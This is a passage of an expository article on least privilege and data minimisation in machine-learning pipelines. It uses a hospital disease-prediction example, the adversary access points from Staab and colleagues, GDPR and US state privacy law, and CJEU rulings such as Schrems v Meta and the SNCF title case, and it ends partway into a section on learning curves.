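# Least Privilege and Data Minimisation in Large-Scale Data Collection and Machine Learning

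## The two principles and the machine-learning pipeline

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. Data minimisation, a principle from privacy law, limits an organisation to collecting and using the personal data that a stated purpose requires. Both are relevant to machine learning because it typically needs large quantities of data, often about people, and those data often pass through several people or organisations.

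In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Staab, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) map the many ways of minimising data in machine learning, using the example of a hospital that wants to predict which patients will develop a certain disease. The hospital gathers patient data through paper forms, online surveys and medical devices. It lacks the resources to build a predictive model, so it sends the data to a cloud provider, which builds the model and later runs it on new patients.

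Some vocabulary first. Machine learning, according to the ICO's *About this guidance*, an introduction by the UK's data protection regulator (the Information Commissioner's Office), is the use of computational techniques to create statistical models, typically from large quantities of data. In the hospital's dataset each past patient has one *record*, and each item in the record, such as age or blood pressure, is an *attribute*. One item is the *target*, the thing to predict: whether the patient went on to develop the disease. The others are *predictors*. During *training*, software adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit the known outcomes reasonably well. During *inference*, the finished model takes a new patient's predictors and returns a risk score. (Confusingly, the field also uses the word in its everyday sense. An inference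 attack works out something about a person that nobody disclosed.)

Each party needs to see different data. A doctor treating a patient may need the whole record. The hospital's analysts need predictors and outcomes, plus a way to match a patient's blood test to a diagnosis made two years later, which a code number does as well as a name. To train the model, the provider needs a table of numbers, but it doesn't need to know what the columns measure or whose data they contain. At inference, it needs only a single row, without the outcome. Few projects start by listing these needs. The ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* reports that data scientists generally assume one organisation will hold all the data centrally, in full and in its original form.

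### Least privilege and need to know

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for computers shared by many people. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege here is permission to perform a specific action, such as reading or writing a file.

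Their paper opens with an airline example that illustrates the principle well. A reservation agent can make or cancel a booking for any passenger they can name. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline might want to keep that list from reservation agents so that police requests for it go to the right level of management.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. If the hospital's appointment software can read only names and times, no mistake in its code will expose a blood test. Least privilege also leaves fewer privileged programs to interact with one another, which makes unintended or improper use less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. This reasoning assumes that something will go wrong. In 1975, nobody had a method for building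 a large system without flaws, and in tests of many different systems, users had always managed to write programs that reached data they had no right to. Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so if a design breaks one, someone should look closely at why.

The military rule of *need to know* is an example of least privilege. Under *need-to-know*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, the holder of official information decides whether a prospective recipient needs that specific information for official duties. A security clearance is not enough by itself. Thousands of people helped plan the Normandy landings of 1944, for instance, but only a few knew the whole plan. One definition collected in Fraunhofer's *Need To Know* treats the two terms as the same idea, with "need to know" usually applied to people and "least privilege" to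 running programs.

Whoever judges what a job requires can also set the limit too low. At Los Alamos during the Second World War, the operators of the calculating machines worked slowly, punching in numbers that nobody had explained to them. Robert Oppenheimer got permission for Richard Feynman to tell them what the numbers were for. By Feynman's account, they then began inventing better methods and working through the night. They had been able to do the job before, in a sense, but not well. Data minimisation involves the same ambiguity. A disease model will usually still run on half the attributes, though it may predict a little worse, and "necessary to complete the job" does not specify whether that is acceptable.

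### How data minimisation differs

Data minimisation requires an organisation to identify the minimum personal data it needs for its purpose and process no more than that. The ICO stresses that the principle does not ban the use of personal data, and that using more data does not automatically break the law.

Both principles depend on what the data is for. A model of a lung disease that depends on local air quality may need a patient's postcode, but for a model of a hereditary blood disorder the postcode is probably excessive. A vague purpose therefore weakens both principles. If the hospital's stated aim is "to improve care", almost any attribute or permission will count as necessary.

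Least privilege governs access to information that somebody already holds, while minimisation also covers the earlier decision about whether anyone should hold it. *Start with security*, a US Federal Trade Commission guide for businesses, treats the two under separate headings. It supports limiting collection on the grounds that "No one can steal what you don't have", and it tells companies to let employees see stored data only as they need to know.

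The guide's cases show why a company needs both principles. According to the FTC's complaint against RockYou, the company asked users for their email account passwords at registration, though it had no use for them, and stored them in readable text. Tighter access rules would have reduced the risk somewhat, but not asking for the passwords would have removed it. In its case against the phone maker BLU, the FTC alleged that a contractor had copied far more data to its own servers than its job required, including the full content of text messages and people's real-time locations. The obvious remedy there was to restrict the contractor's access. Both cases ended in settlements, without court findings on the allegations.

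The meaning of "data minimisation" varies between fields. The Kantara Initiative's *Privacy Principles* reproduces the 2011 principles of the international privacy standard ISO/IEC 29100, which treat "collection limitation" as separate from "data minimization". The data minimization principle includes an explicit need-to-know rule and a duty to keep down the number of people with access, so it comes close to least privilege for personal data. In European law and most of the machine-learning literature, data minimisation also covers collection.

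American health privacy rules have a third formula, the "minimum necessary" standard. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US health department (HHS), requires a hospital to identify which staff need health information for their jobs, which categories they need, and on what conditions. Doctors and nurses can have access to the entire record if the hospital's policy provides for it, and the standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment. The regulation, as quoted in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, also binds a hospital's "business associates", the outside firms that handle health data on its behalf. It covers using the information, disclosing it, and requesting it from other such bodies. It does not list the questions a hospital asks its own patients, so the standard is closer in spirit to least privilege than to data minimisation.

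The other big difference is that permissions come in separate units that can be counted. An administrator can list every permission on a system and remove the ones that nobody needs. Information cannot be divided this way, because people can infer one fact from others. Saltzer and Schroeder described a system that releases statistics about a file but no individual entry. They noted that someone might still deduce the entries through statistical tests, but left this problem outside the scope of their paper.

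Suppose a clerk may see the average salary in a department of ten people, but no individual salary. In March the average is 50,000, so the total is 500,000. One person then leaves, no other salary changes, and in April the remaining nine average 48,000, a total of 432,000. Using only permitted access, the clerk can work out that the person who left earned 68,000, which the permissions were supposed to hide.

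Machine learning makes this worse because its methods work by finding statistical relations between attributes. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) point out that a privilege in security engineering is a clearly defined action that someone is authorised to perform, and that it has no straightforward equivalent in a learning system. A photograph that a person submits to prove their identity may also reveal their race. They cite earlier experiments in which the internal features of a model built to classify gender also revealed race. To apply least privilege to machine learning, they have to redefine a privilege as the ability to learn the value of an attribute.

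Deleting a column from the hospital's data therefore protects patients less than it seems to. If the hospital withholds a patient's diagnosis but sends the list of prescriptions, a regular order for insulin still reveals diabetes. Staab and colleagues regard the number of exposed attributes as a naive measure of risk because it ignores correlations between them.

Permissions are also easier to take back than data. The hospital can close the provider's account, but the provider keeps whatever it has already copied. Saltzer and Schroeder called control after release "putting strings on information", and gave the example of a tax adviser who should not pass a client's income on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They wrote that computer systems able to enforce such restrictions were rare and incomplete. Contracts and penalties can provide some of this control, but the surest protection against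 misuse by a recipient is not to send the data. It is therefore important to know exactly where data change hands in a machine-learning project.

### The pipeline and its six access points

Staab and colleagues describe a project like the hospital's as a pipeline with three parties. The patients supply data about themselves and are called *data subjects* in privacy standards such as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Privacy framework* (2023). The hospital is the *collector*, and it is also the *controller* because it decides why and how the data is processed. The cloud provider is the *service provider*, which trains and runs the model. When a company trains its own models on data it gathers itself, it is both the collector and the service provider.

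Training data move through the pipeline in this order:

1. *Collection.* Patients hand over their data. They may alter them first, for instance by leaving a question blank, or by using a device that adds random noise to its readings.
2. *Preprocessing.* The hospital pools the records, merges or drops some measurements, and removes names and other direct identifiers.
3. *Training.* The provider computes the model's parameters from the preprocessed table.
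4. *Storage.* The hospital may keep some version of the data, to improve the model later or to use in another project.

Inference follows much the same route, but for one patient at a time. The hospital receives new measurements, preprocesses them as before, gets a risk score from the provider's model, and may pass the score on to the patient.

Someone could get hold of the data between any two of these steps. Staab and colleagues call whoever does so an *adversary*, and distinguish six kinds by what they can access. An adversary may be a thief who breaks in or one of the parties itself, such as a hospital that its patients do not trust, and the risk to the patient is the same in both cases.

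| Access point | When | What the adversary gets in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| T-Collect | Training | Patients' answers and readings as they reach the hospital |
| T-Preprocess | Training | The cleaned table, before the provider trains on it |
| I-Collect | Inference | A new patient's data as they reach the hospital |
| I-Preprocess | Inference | The cleaned version of those data, on its way to the provider |
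| A-Store | Any time | Whatever the hospital has kept |
| A-Model | After training | The model |

Unlike in the other rows, the adversary in the last row has only the model and no patient records, but the model's parameters or outputs can still reveal information about patients. The ICO gives the example of a model that predicts when a patient will leave hospital. Such a model tends to make unusually confident predictions about people whose records it was trained on, so an attacker who already has some data about a person can use it to find out whether that person was in the training set. If so, the attacker learns that the person visited one of the hospitals during the period of collection. If the model was trained on patients with HIV or dementia, the attacker also learns the diagnosis. Some models expose records without any attack. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models,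 two older but still common methods, contain some of the training records in raw form by design, so anyone who receives the model also receives those records.

Real projects have more than six such points. The ICO notes that organisations copy training data out of its original setting, convert it into various formats, and share and store it in several places, sometimes with third parties. Every compressed file that an engineer makes for a transfer and forgets to delete is another place where an attacker could get the data.

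### What to reduce, and where

Staab and colleagues define minimisation in machine learning as any change to the data that reduces the information available to at least one of these six adversaries. This definition is broader than the legal rule. Under it, a hospital that keeps all its data but sends the provider less has minimised data, even if it did not need everything it kept.

The change can take several forms. *Record reduction*, or horizontal minimisation, means using fewer patients' records. If the hospital trains on 2,000 patients instead of the planned 10,000, the 8,000 left out are not exposed, but each of the 2,000 is as exposed as under the original plan. *Attribute reduction*, or vertical minimisation, means recording less about each patient. The hospital can drop an attribute, coarsen it (an age range in place of an exact age), or blur it with random noise. It can also *transform*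 a record into a representation, a list of numbers that a model can use but a person cannot read. A representation can still identify someone. The ICO's example is the faceprint, a set of measurements that a recognition system computes from a photograph. It means little to a human observer, but the system can use it to identify the person.

Any of these changes can happen before or after the data leave the patient, and the timing determines whom the patient has to trust. Suppose the disease model works just as well with a patient's age range as with the exact date of birth.

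The hospital's form, even a paper one, can ask for the range alone. The hospital then never has the date, so a dishonest employee, a burglar or the provider cannot take it from the hospital's files. An app on the patient's phone could also keep the date from the hospital by converting it before sending anything, but the patient would have to trust the app. Alternatively, the hospital can collect the date and convert it before passing the record on. That protects the patient against the provider, but the patient must rely on the hospital's honesty, staff and storage. The provider could instead receive the exact date and train the model with a method that adds noise, so that outsiders who query the model learn little about any one patient. The patient must then trust both the hospital and the provider, and is protected only against people who get access to the finished model.

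According to Staab and colleagues, a defence that works early in the pipeline in many cases also helps later on, whereas one designed for a late point assumes that every earlier party behaves well. Encryption is an exception. Some cryptographic methods let a provider train a model on data it cannot read, which defeats an adversary at the point of collection. However, the resulting model is ideally identical to one trained on the unencrypted data, so it leaks just as much to anyone who attacks it.

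The ICO advises applying privacy-enhancing techniques before collecting personal data wherever possible. However, six of the thirteen families of techniques that Staab and colleagues classify work only after the full data have left the person. Four work only before that point, and three work at either time. Researchers developed most of these families for other purposes, such as saving storage or improving accuracy.

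Part of the reason is that finding out whether an age range is good enough normally requires comparing it with some patients' exact ages. The first methods designed specifically to coarsen attributes protected people at inference but started with a fully detailed training set. A later method that Staab and colleagues describe needs fewer full-detail records, so fewer patients have to share all their details to let the others share less.

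## How privacy law decides what data are necessary

Whether an age range is good enough for the hospital's model is partly a legal question. Privacy laws in Europe and the United States limit organisations to the data they need, but the laws use different tests of need. The test may be a purpose the organisation has written down, the job of the person receiving the data, or the product a customer asked for. The choice of test is important in machine learning because a model can nearly always make some use of more data.

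### From secret files to necessary data

In 1973, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, proposed a code of "fair information practices" for computerised records. *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, from the American non-profit Electronic Privacy Information Center, reproduces the principles. Under the code, organisations could not keep secret systems of personal records. People had to be able to see and correct their records, and to stop information they had given for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Record keepers had to make sure the data were reliable and guard against misuse.

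The code did not limit how much an organisation could collect, so an agency that openly asked for everything and kept to its stated purpose would have complied. The Privacy Act of 1974 went further by allowing federal agencies to keep only information "relevant and necessary" to a purpose that a statute or presidential order requires of them, but it did not apply to private companies. According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019), the United States applied the fair information practices seriously only to government and credit reporting, while Europe extended them to nearly everyone who processes personal data.

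The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published privacy guidelines in 1980 with a "collection limitation" principle, which begins "There should be limits to the collection of personal data". The principle requires data to be collected by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent, but it does not specify any other limits. A separate principle requires data to be relevant to their purpose. This excludes a patient's shoe size from a model of lung disease, but does not stop a hospital from collecting a hundred relevant attributes when ten would do.

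The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 closed that gap, at least on paper. It required data to be "adequate, relevant and not excessive" in relation to their purposes, a phrase that European governments had already used in a 1981 treaty. The purpose now also limited the amount of data, so collecting a hundred attributes could break the law even if each was relevant. But "not excessive" leaves some leeway, since a hospital that needed ten attributes and collected twelve could argue that the extra two were not excessive.

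The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purposes. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) call this somewhat stricter than the directive's wording, because anything above the minimum now counts as excess. Under that reading, the two extra attributes would have to be removed.

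The GDPR also added accountability to the directive's list of principles, according to *Principles Relating to Processing (Article 5 GDPR)*, a commentary by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing. Controllers must be able to show that they comply, so the hospital needs a reason on file for each attribute. Hoofnagle and colleagues nevertheless describe the GDPR as an evolution for any company that had obeyed the directive, though they think few had, because the fines were so low.

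### The test in the GDPR

A controller has to begin with the purpose, because data can only be necessary for a purpose. Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and *Principles of Data Protection*, guidance from the Irish Data Protection Commission, has controllers decide on them at the time of collection. A *specified* purpose is precise enough for someone to check the data against it. An *explicit* purpose is clear to the people concerned. A *legitimate* purpose also complies with other law, such as discrimination and employment law.

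The requirement to state a specific purpose causes the most trouble for companies that build models. The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of EU regulators that issued guidance before the GDPR applied, considered "improving user experience" too vague. Biega and Finck point out that many recommendation and profiling systems have roughly this purpose. They also think a company can solve the problem by wording its purpose more precisely. A video service that writes "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely meet the requirement without changing the data it collects.

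Biega and Finck give the example of a Belgian school that emailed parents with all the addresses visible. The regulator found a breach because parents did not need one another's addresses to receive the information. Biega and Finck wonder whether it would still have found one if the school had declared a second purpose, networking between parents.

The wording of the purpose has more effect later, when the controller wants to use the data for something else. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits further processing that is "incompatible" with the original purpose. Regulators consider how closely the two purposes are related, what people could reasonably expect when they gave the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards the controller has adopted. A shop that collected addresses for billing cannot use them to recommend products by neighbourhood. A narrow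 purpose therefore easily satisfies the law at the start but restricts the controller later, so companies have a reason to declare purposes they do not yet have.

Once the purpose is fixed, the controller checks the data against the three adjectives in Article 5(1)(c).

*Relevant* data have some bearing on the purpose. Biega and Finck give the example of an online shop that asks for a full date of birth to recommend products. The date is irrelevant to most product recommendations, and the shop probably wants it for something else.

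Data are *adequate* if they are sufficient for the purpose, and this requirement can oblige a controller to collect more. If the hospital's past patients were nearly all men, a model trained on their records may work badly for women. Complying with the minimisation rule could then involve adding women's records, or an attribute that matters mostly for women. Biega and Finck connect adequacy with fairness, another principle in Article 5, and note that the article does not rank its principles.

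Personal data are *necessary* if the controller cannot achieve its purpose without them. If it can get the same result with less personal data, or with anonymous data, processing the surplus is probably unlawful. The controller has to apply this test separately to each purpose. The hospital may need a patient's phone number to arrange appointments, but that does not entitle it to put the number in the training table.

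A controller also needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, but Hoofnagle and colleagues note that the principles in Article 5 continue to apply after a person has consented. A patient's consent therefore does not justify collecting irrelevant data, such as shoe size.

Article 25 requires controllers to build data minimisation into a system both when they choose how to process data and while they process them, taking account of cost, available technology and risk. Under Article 25(2), the default settings must confine processing to the data necessary for each specific purpose. This requirement covers the amount of data, the extent of processing, the storage period and who can access the data. The limit on access brings least privilege into European privacy law. If the hospital's software shows every analyst the full record unless an administrator intervenes, the hospital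 may breach Article 25 even though it had good reason to collect everything in the record.

### Two judgments on necessity

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the GDPR for national courts, which then decide the individual disputes. Two of its recent judgments deal with minimisation, one about nearly everything Meta collects about people for advertising and one about a single box on a railway's booking form.

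Maximilian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, sued Meta over the data it used to aim advertisements at him on Facebook. The press release for the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024) describes how Meta tracked users across the web. When a website owner embeds Facebook's "like" button in a page, loading the page sends its address and other technical data to Meta, even if the visitor never clicks the button. Other sites use cookies or "pixels" that also send Meta data about visits. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Maximilian Schrems v Meta* (2024), a barristers' bulletin, some of the sites that sent data to Meta catered to gay users. Schrems had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but he received advertisements related to it.

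The Austrian Supreme Court asked whether Meta could use all these data for advertising without any limit on time or type. The CJEU ruled in *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024) that Article 5(1)(c) prohibits this, whether the controller got the data on its own platform or elsewhere. As 5 Essex Chambers explain, the Court relied on its ruling in an earlier tax case that a controller may not collect personal data in a "generalised and indiscriminate manner". It found that using all the data for advertising, however sensitive, interfered disproportionately with users' rights. Storage time also affects proportionality because, in the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary of the Court's reasoning, the longer a company keeps data, the more serious the consequences for a person's private life may be.

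Schrems had also mentioned his orientation at a public panel discussion in 2019. The GDPR relaxes its special protection for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court accepted that the remark might qualify, but held that it did not entitle Meta to process other data about his orientation from partner websites and apps.

The judgment prohibits having no limits but does not specify which limits would be enough. For example, Meta could delete browsing data after two years or after two months, and could treat data from health sites differently from data from shoe shops.

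In the other case, the French association Mousse complained that the rail company SNCF Connect made every customer choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" before buying a ticket. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, rejected the complaint in 2021. It accepted that the company needed titles to address customers in the customary way.

The press release for the CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) sets out the Court's reasoning, which is a good model of the necessity test. SNCF Connect argued partly that the processing was necessary to perform its contract with the customer, which requires the processing to be "objectively indispensable" to proper performance. The contract was for a train journey. The company did have to write to customers, for instance to send a ticket, but a greeting that did not depend on gender would be a workable and less intrusive solution.

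SNCF Connect could also point to services for which gender matters, such as night-train compartments reserved for women. *Do you really need my title* (2025), a commentary on a European consumer law blog, explains that under the judgment, a need for some night-train passengers does not justify collecting the data from all daytime passengers. The Court also held that customary practice cannot establish necessity, and that a right to object afterwards does not excuse the original collection.

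The case then went back to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which announced its ruling in July 2025 in *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*. The court recognised that many customers may like the customary form of address, but found that an optional field would satisfy them just as well, so a compulsory one went beyond what was strictly necessary. It annulled the CNIL's decision and ordered the CNIL to reconsider the complaint.

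British courts do not have to follow either judgment, but UK law remains close to the GDPR. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) expected British courts to reach similar outcomes in similar cases.

The title case was easy in one respect, because a train ticket works just as well without the passenger's title. A model trained without a particular attribute often works almost as well as one trained with it, and neither judgment addresses whether data are necessary when leaving them out makes the result slightly worse.

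### Three American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law for businesses. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and states have written their own laws for other companies. These laws use the word "necessary", as the GDPR does, but apply it to different things.

| Rule | What the data must be necessary for | Who sets that yardstick |
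|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A specified purpose | The controller |
| HIPAA | The recipient's task | The hospital, and sometimes the recipient |
| California | A purpose that fits what consumers expect | The business, within those expectations |
| Maryland | A product or service the consumer requested | The consumer, by requesting it |

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard limits what recipients see, but not what a hospital asks its patients. It sometimes lets the recipient judge how much data it needs. Where reasonable, the hospital may accept a requester's own statement that it is asking for the minimum, if the requester is a public official, another organisation under HIPAA, or a researcher with the right approval from an ethics or privacy board. This is practical because a hospital can hardly audit every study.

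The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context of collection. The state's regulations also test the purpose itself against what a consumer would reasonably expect, which the GDPR's text does only indirectly. The relevant factors include the consumer's relationship with the business, the kind and amount of data, and how clearly the business explained the purpose. For example, someone who provides a fingerprint to unlock a phone probably expects the manufacturer to use it only for that.

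A Californian business must then compare the minimum information that would achieve the purpose, the possible harm to consumers, and any safeguards, such as encryption or automatic deletion. If the purpose falls outside consumers' expectations and is not otherwise compatible with the context, the business needs their consent.

Under Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, businesses cannot choose the standard for judging which data are necessary. They may collect only the personal data reasonably necessary and proportionate "to provide or maintain a specific product or service requested by the consumer". For sensitive data, the standard is "strictly necessary", and it applies to processing and sharing as well as collection, even if the consumer consents. The act took effect in October 2025 and covers processing from April 2026. Its standard resembles one in the American Data Privacy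 and Protection Act, a 2022 federal bill that Congress never passed.

### One weather app, three answers

Suppose a company runs a weather app that shows the forecast for wherever the user is. It now wants to store a year of each user's location history and train a model to predict where people will be the next morning. Someone who usually takes the train to another city on Thursdays would then see that city's forecast on Wednesday night.

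Under the GDPR, the company needs a more specific purpose than "improving our service". "Predicting a user's location for the next morning in order to show the right forecast" is probably specific enough. If the company wants to reuse locations that it collected for current forecasts, it must also show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility is easier to show because both purposes concern forecasts, but harder because a year of movements reveals far more about a person than one request for today's weather.

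The company also needs a legal ground. After the railway judgment, it would struggle to argue that the history is indispensable to its contract, because users can type in a city name instead. It would have to rely on consent or on its legitimate interests, and relying on legitimate interests requires passing a separate necessity test.

Location data are obviously relevant. To be adequate, the history must cover enough kinds of people, since a model trained on office workers will do badly for nurses on night shifts. It is harder to decide which data are necessary. The model predicts a city, so it hardly needs coordinates accurate to ten metres or a reading every minute. It may need only one month of history instead of twelve, or a few thousand volunteers instead of every user. Under Article 25(2), the app's default settings must reflect these decisions. The GDPR may well allow some version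 of the project, but probably not the company's original plan.

California's law leads to a similar result, but it starts from what users expect. A user who opens a weather app expects it to use the current location. Few would expect the company to keep a year's history for training, so the company must either explain this prominently enough to change what users expect or get their consent. It must then weigh the possible harm. The state's regulations use precise location as an example, because it can reveal visits to a doctor. Hourly readings rounded to the nearest city and automatically deleted after training would be much more likely to comply than the raw history.

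In Maryland, location data that place someone within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres) are sensitive, so the company may process them only if they are strictly necessary for the product the user requested. A forecast for the user's current position does not require last year's movements. The company therefore may not process the raw history of a user who asked only for that forecast, even if they consent.

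Two changes could help the company. First, it could offer the morning prediction as a separate feature. For users who switch it on, their own history is arguably necessary to what they requested. It is much less clear whether the company may also use that history to train a model that serves *other* users. Second, the company could record only the city, which would take the data out of the sensitive category. Collection would still have to serve a requested product, but the company could more easily reuse what it had properly collected, because for ordinary data Maryland allows further processing that is compatible with the disclosed purposes.

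Congress may replace both state laws with the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans introduced in April 2026. A summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *House Republicans Introduce Secure Data Act* (2026), lists data minimisation among the bill's duties, and another firm, Hunton (2026), reports that the bill mostly follows the framework common to comprehensive state privacy laws. Most of those laws, beginning with Virginia's, limit collection to what is adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes a company has *disclosed*. If the federal duty works the same way, the weather company could meet much of it by disclosing the training in its privacy policy.

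The bill would override almost all state privacy laws, according to StateScoop (2026), and members of a House subcommittee split along party lines over it at a hearing on June 3. Kerry (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, wrote that the bill departed significantly from earlier bipartisan drafts and made agreement harder. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, called it a major step back from those drafts. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026).

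### Can the rule work for machine learning?

Biega and Finck quote several scholars who doubt that any rule of this kind can survive modern data analysis. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued in 2016 that big data will reach its potential only if organisations gather data on an unprecedented scale and reuse them repeatedly for different purposes. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded in the same year that the law would have to abandon purpose limitation. Bert-Jaap Koops asked who "in his right mind" could look at the world and claim that a principle of data minimisation exists.

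Koops's remark is about compliance, and widespread disobedience doesn't show that a rule is unworkable. The argument from reuse is more serious. Analysts often learn what data are good for only by analysing them. Biega and Finck give the example of a voice-controlled device, whose recordings of people's commands can also train algorithms that predict something about the speaker's health. When somebody asked the device for a song, its maker could not have shown that the recording was necessary for a medical purpose nobody had thought of. The relevance of data also changes over time. As an international working group of regulators observed, data become more meaningful in combination with other data and more computing power, so an attribute with no apparent use today may have one next year.

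One proposed solution is to regulate only how organisations use data and let them collect freely. But this gives up the protection that minimisation offers against theft and against the controller later deciding to use the data differently. It also requires regulators to see how companies use data internally, which is harder than checking which data a form collects.

Biega and Finck, a computer scientist and a lawyer, think the principles can work. They cite evidence that many systems could run on much less data than they use, and they propose a way to make the legal test measurable. On their reading, the purpose of collecting data for a recommender or a search engine is to improve its performance. The controller should specify what will improve, such as search results on certain topics, and how the improvement will be measured, for instance by whether relevant documents appear a set number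 of places higher in the list. Data that do not contribute to the stated improvement are then unnecessary.

The compatibility of purposes could also become measurable. Suppose an outdoor shop collects product ratings to recommend hiking gear and later starts to sell hiking clothes. If customers' tastes in the two are correlated, the ratings that improve gear recommendations will probably improve clothing recommendations too. Biega and Finck suggest that the shop could treat such a correlation as a sign that the purposes are compatible. It would not be proof, because shopping habits also correlate with pregnancy and illness, and no customer would regard predicting those as part of the same service.

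The controller would still have to choose a measure, and the choice can change the legal result. Suppose a recommender has 100 users, and collecting an extra attribute from all of them reduces the prediction error by 0.1 for 90 users and increases it by 0.2 for the other 10. The average error falls by (90 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.07, so the attribute counts as necessary if the purpose is to improve the service on average. If the purpose is to improve it for each person who supplies data, the controller cannot justify collecting the attribute from those 10. Biega and Finck identify both readings, and the GDPR does not specify which one applies.

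Predictions for one user also depend on other users' data. If the company stops collecting the attribute from the 10, the model has less data to learn from, and predictions for the 90 may get worse. Users also have different purposes. One person rates films to get recommendations, while another wants a diary of everything they have watched, and deleting old ratings would ruin the diary.

A measurable test also creates some bad incentives, as Biega and Finck acknowledge. A company could choose an algorithm that needs a lot of data and then claim the data are necessary. It could also request a large set of attributes that all appear to contribute, even though a different, smaller set would work about as well. An outsider would find this hard to detect, because proving that a set is the minimum means ruling out the smaller alternatives, and 30 attributes have more than a billion possible subsets.

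Their proposal works well for systems whose purpose is known, but it helps much less with the voice recordings, whose purpose is decided only after they are collected. For those, a controller has to look to the GDPR's exceptions. The GDPR does not treat further processing for scientific research or statistics as incompatible with the original purpose, and the research exception extends to privately funded work. It is unclear how far that exception covers companies in which the same people do research and build products.

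Training a model resembles producing a statistic, and Biega and Finck suggest that training on many people's data might qualify for the statistics exception, whereas applying the model to one person would not. They add that training and application cannot be separated in some recommenders, which compute each user's recommendations directly from the training data. They also suggest that training which qualifies would be exempt from data minimisation. That seems too generous, because Article 89, which governs both exceptions, requires safeguards whose aims include minimisation. The GDPR's explanatory recitals also exclude statistical results used to support decisions about particular people, and the hospital wants its risk scores for such decisions.

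The critics are right that the GDPR obstructs open-ended reuse of personal data, as its drafters intended. But this does not support their stronger claim that machine learning as such cannot comply. The hospital knows what it wants to predict before it collects any data, and so do many other organisations that train models for a particular task. The claim is more plausible for general-purpose models, whose developers do not know in advance what people will use them for. Regulators' guidance on scraping and a proposed amendment to the GDPR address that case separately.

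### How accurate may a model be?

Even when the purpose is clear, the test needs a number that none of these laws provides. For example, the weather app's engineers might find that guessing everyone will wake up in their home city is right 75% of the time. A model with one week of each user's history might be right 80% of the time, rising to 88% with one month and 90% with a year.

How much history the company needs depends on its purpose. A week is enough to beat the simple guess, but being right at least 85% of the time takes about a month. To predict as accurately as possible, the company needs the year, and probably a second year after that. A dataset is minimal for a target accuracy *t* if it reaches *t* and no less intrusive dataset does. The GDPR requires the minimum but does not specify what *t* should be.

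The Court has used two wordings that lead to the same answer for a form of address but can lead to different answers for a model. When a controller relies on its legitimate interests, the Court considers whether less restrictive means could reasonably achieve them just as effectively. Read literally, that favours collecting the full year of data, since 88% accuracy is not as good as 90%. In the railway case, under the contract ground, it was enough that a *workable* alternative existed. A model that is right 88% of the time is surely workable, so this wording can favour collecting eleven fewer months of everybody's movements.

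Proportionality partly solves this problem. A court could find that two percentage points of accuracy do not justify so much extra surveillance in a weather app, and accept the same trade-off in a model that detects sepsis. That seems sensible, but someone has to weigh accuracy against intrusion without a common unit, and a controller cannot easily predict the result when it designs the system.

The American rules have the same gap. California's regulations also consider harm and safeguards but don't specify how to weigh them against accuracy. Maryland's standard depends on the product the consumer requests, but the consumer doesn't specify how good that product must be. Under HIPAA, a hospital can describe the analyst's task as building a model or as building the best possible model, and the minimum necessary data depend on which description it chooses.

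Regulators have come closest to defining what data are necessary by suggesting a method. According to Biega and Finck, the British and Norwegian authorities suggest that controllers study learning curves, which plot a model's performance against the amount of training data. A curve shows how much accuracy each further batch of data adds, but not when to stop collecting data. Biega and Finck found no detailed operational guidance on when to stop.

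In practice, the controller sets the target, and a regulator or court may later disagree. The timing of that choice makes some difference. If the weather company writes down 85% before it runs the experiment, and explains why users need that much, an inspector can compare the data it kept with the data it needed. If it sets the target after seeing the results, it can defend keeping a year of location history by pointing out that the curve was still rising.

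## Limiting how many people's records are collected

The learning curves that the British and Norwegian regulators recommend usually have a similar shape. A model's error falls quickly with the first records, then more slowly, and eventually hardly at all. A common formula for this is

error = a × n⁻ᵇ + c

where n is the number of records. The first part is the error that more records can remove: a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. The constant c is a floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited records. There may be a floor because the attributes leave out something important, because the model is too simple, or because chance partly decides who falls ill.

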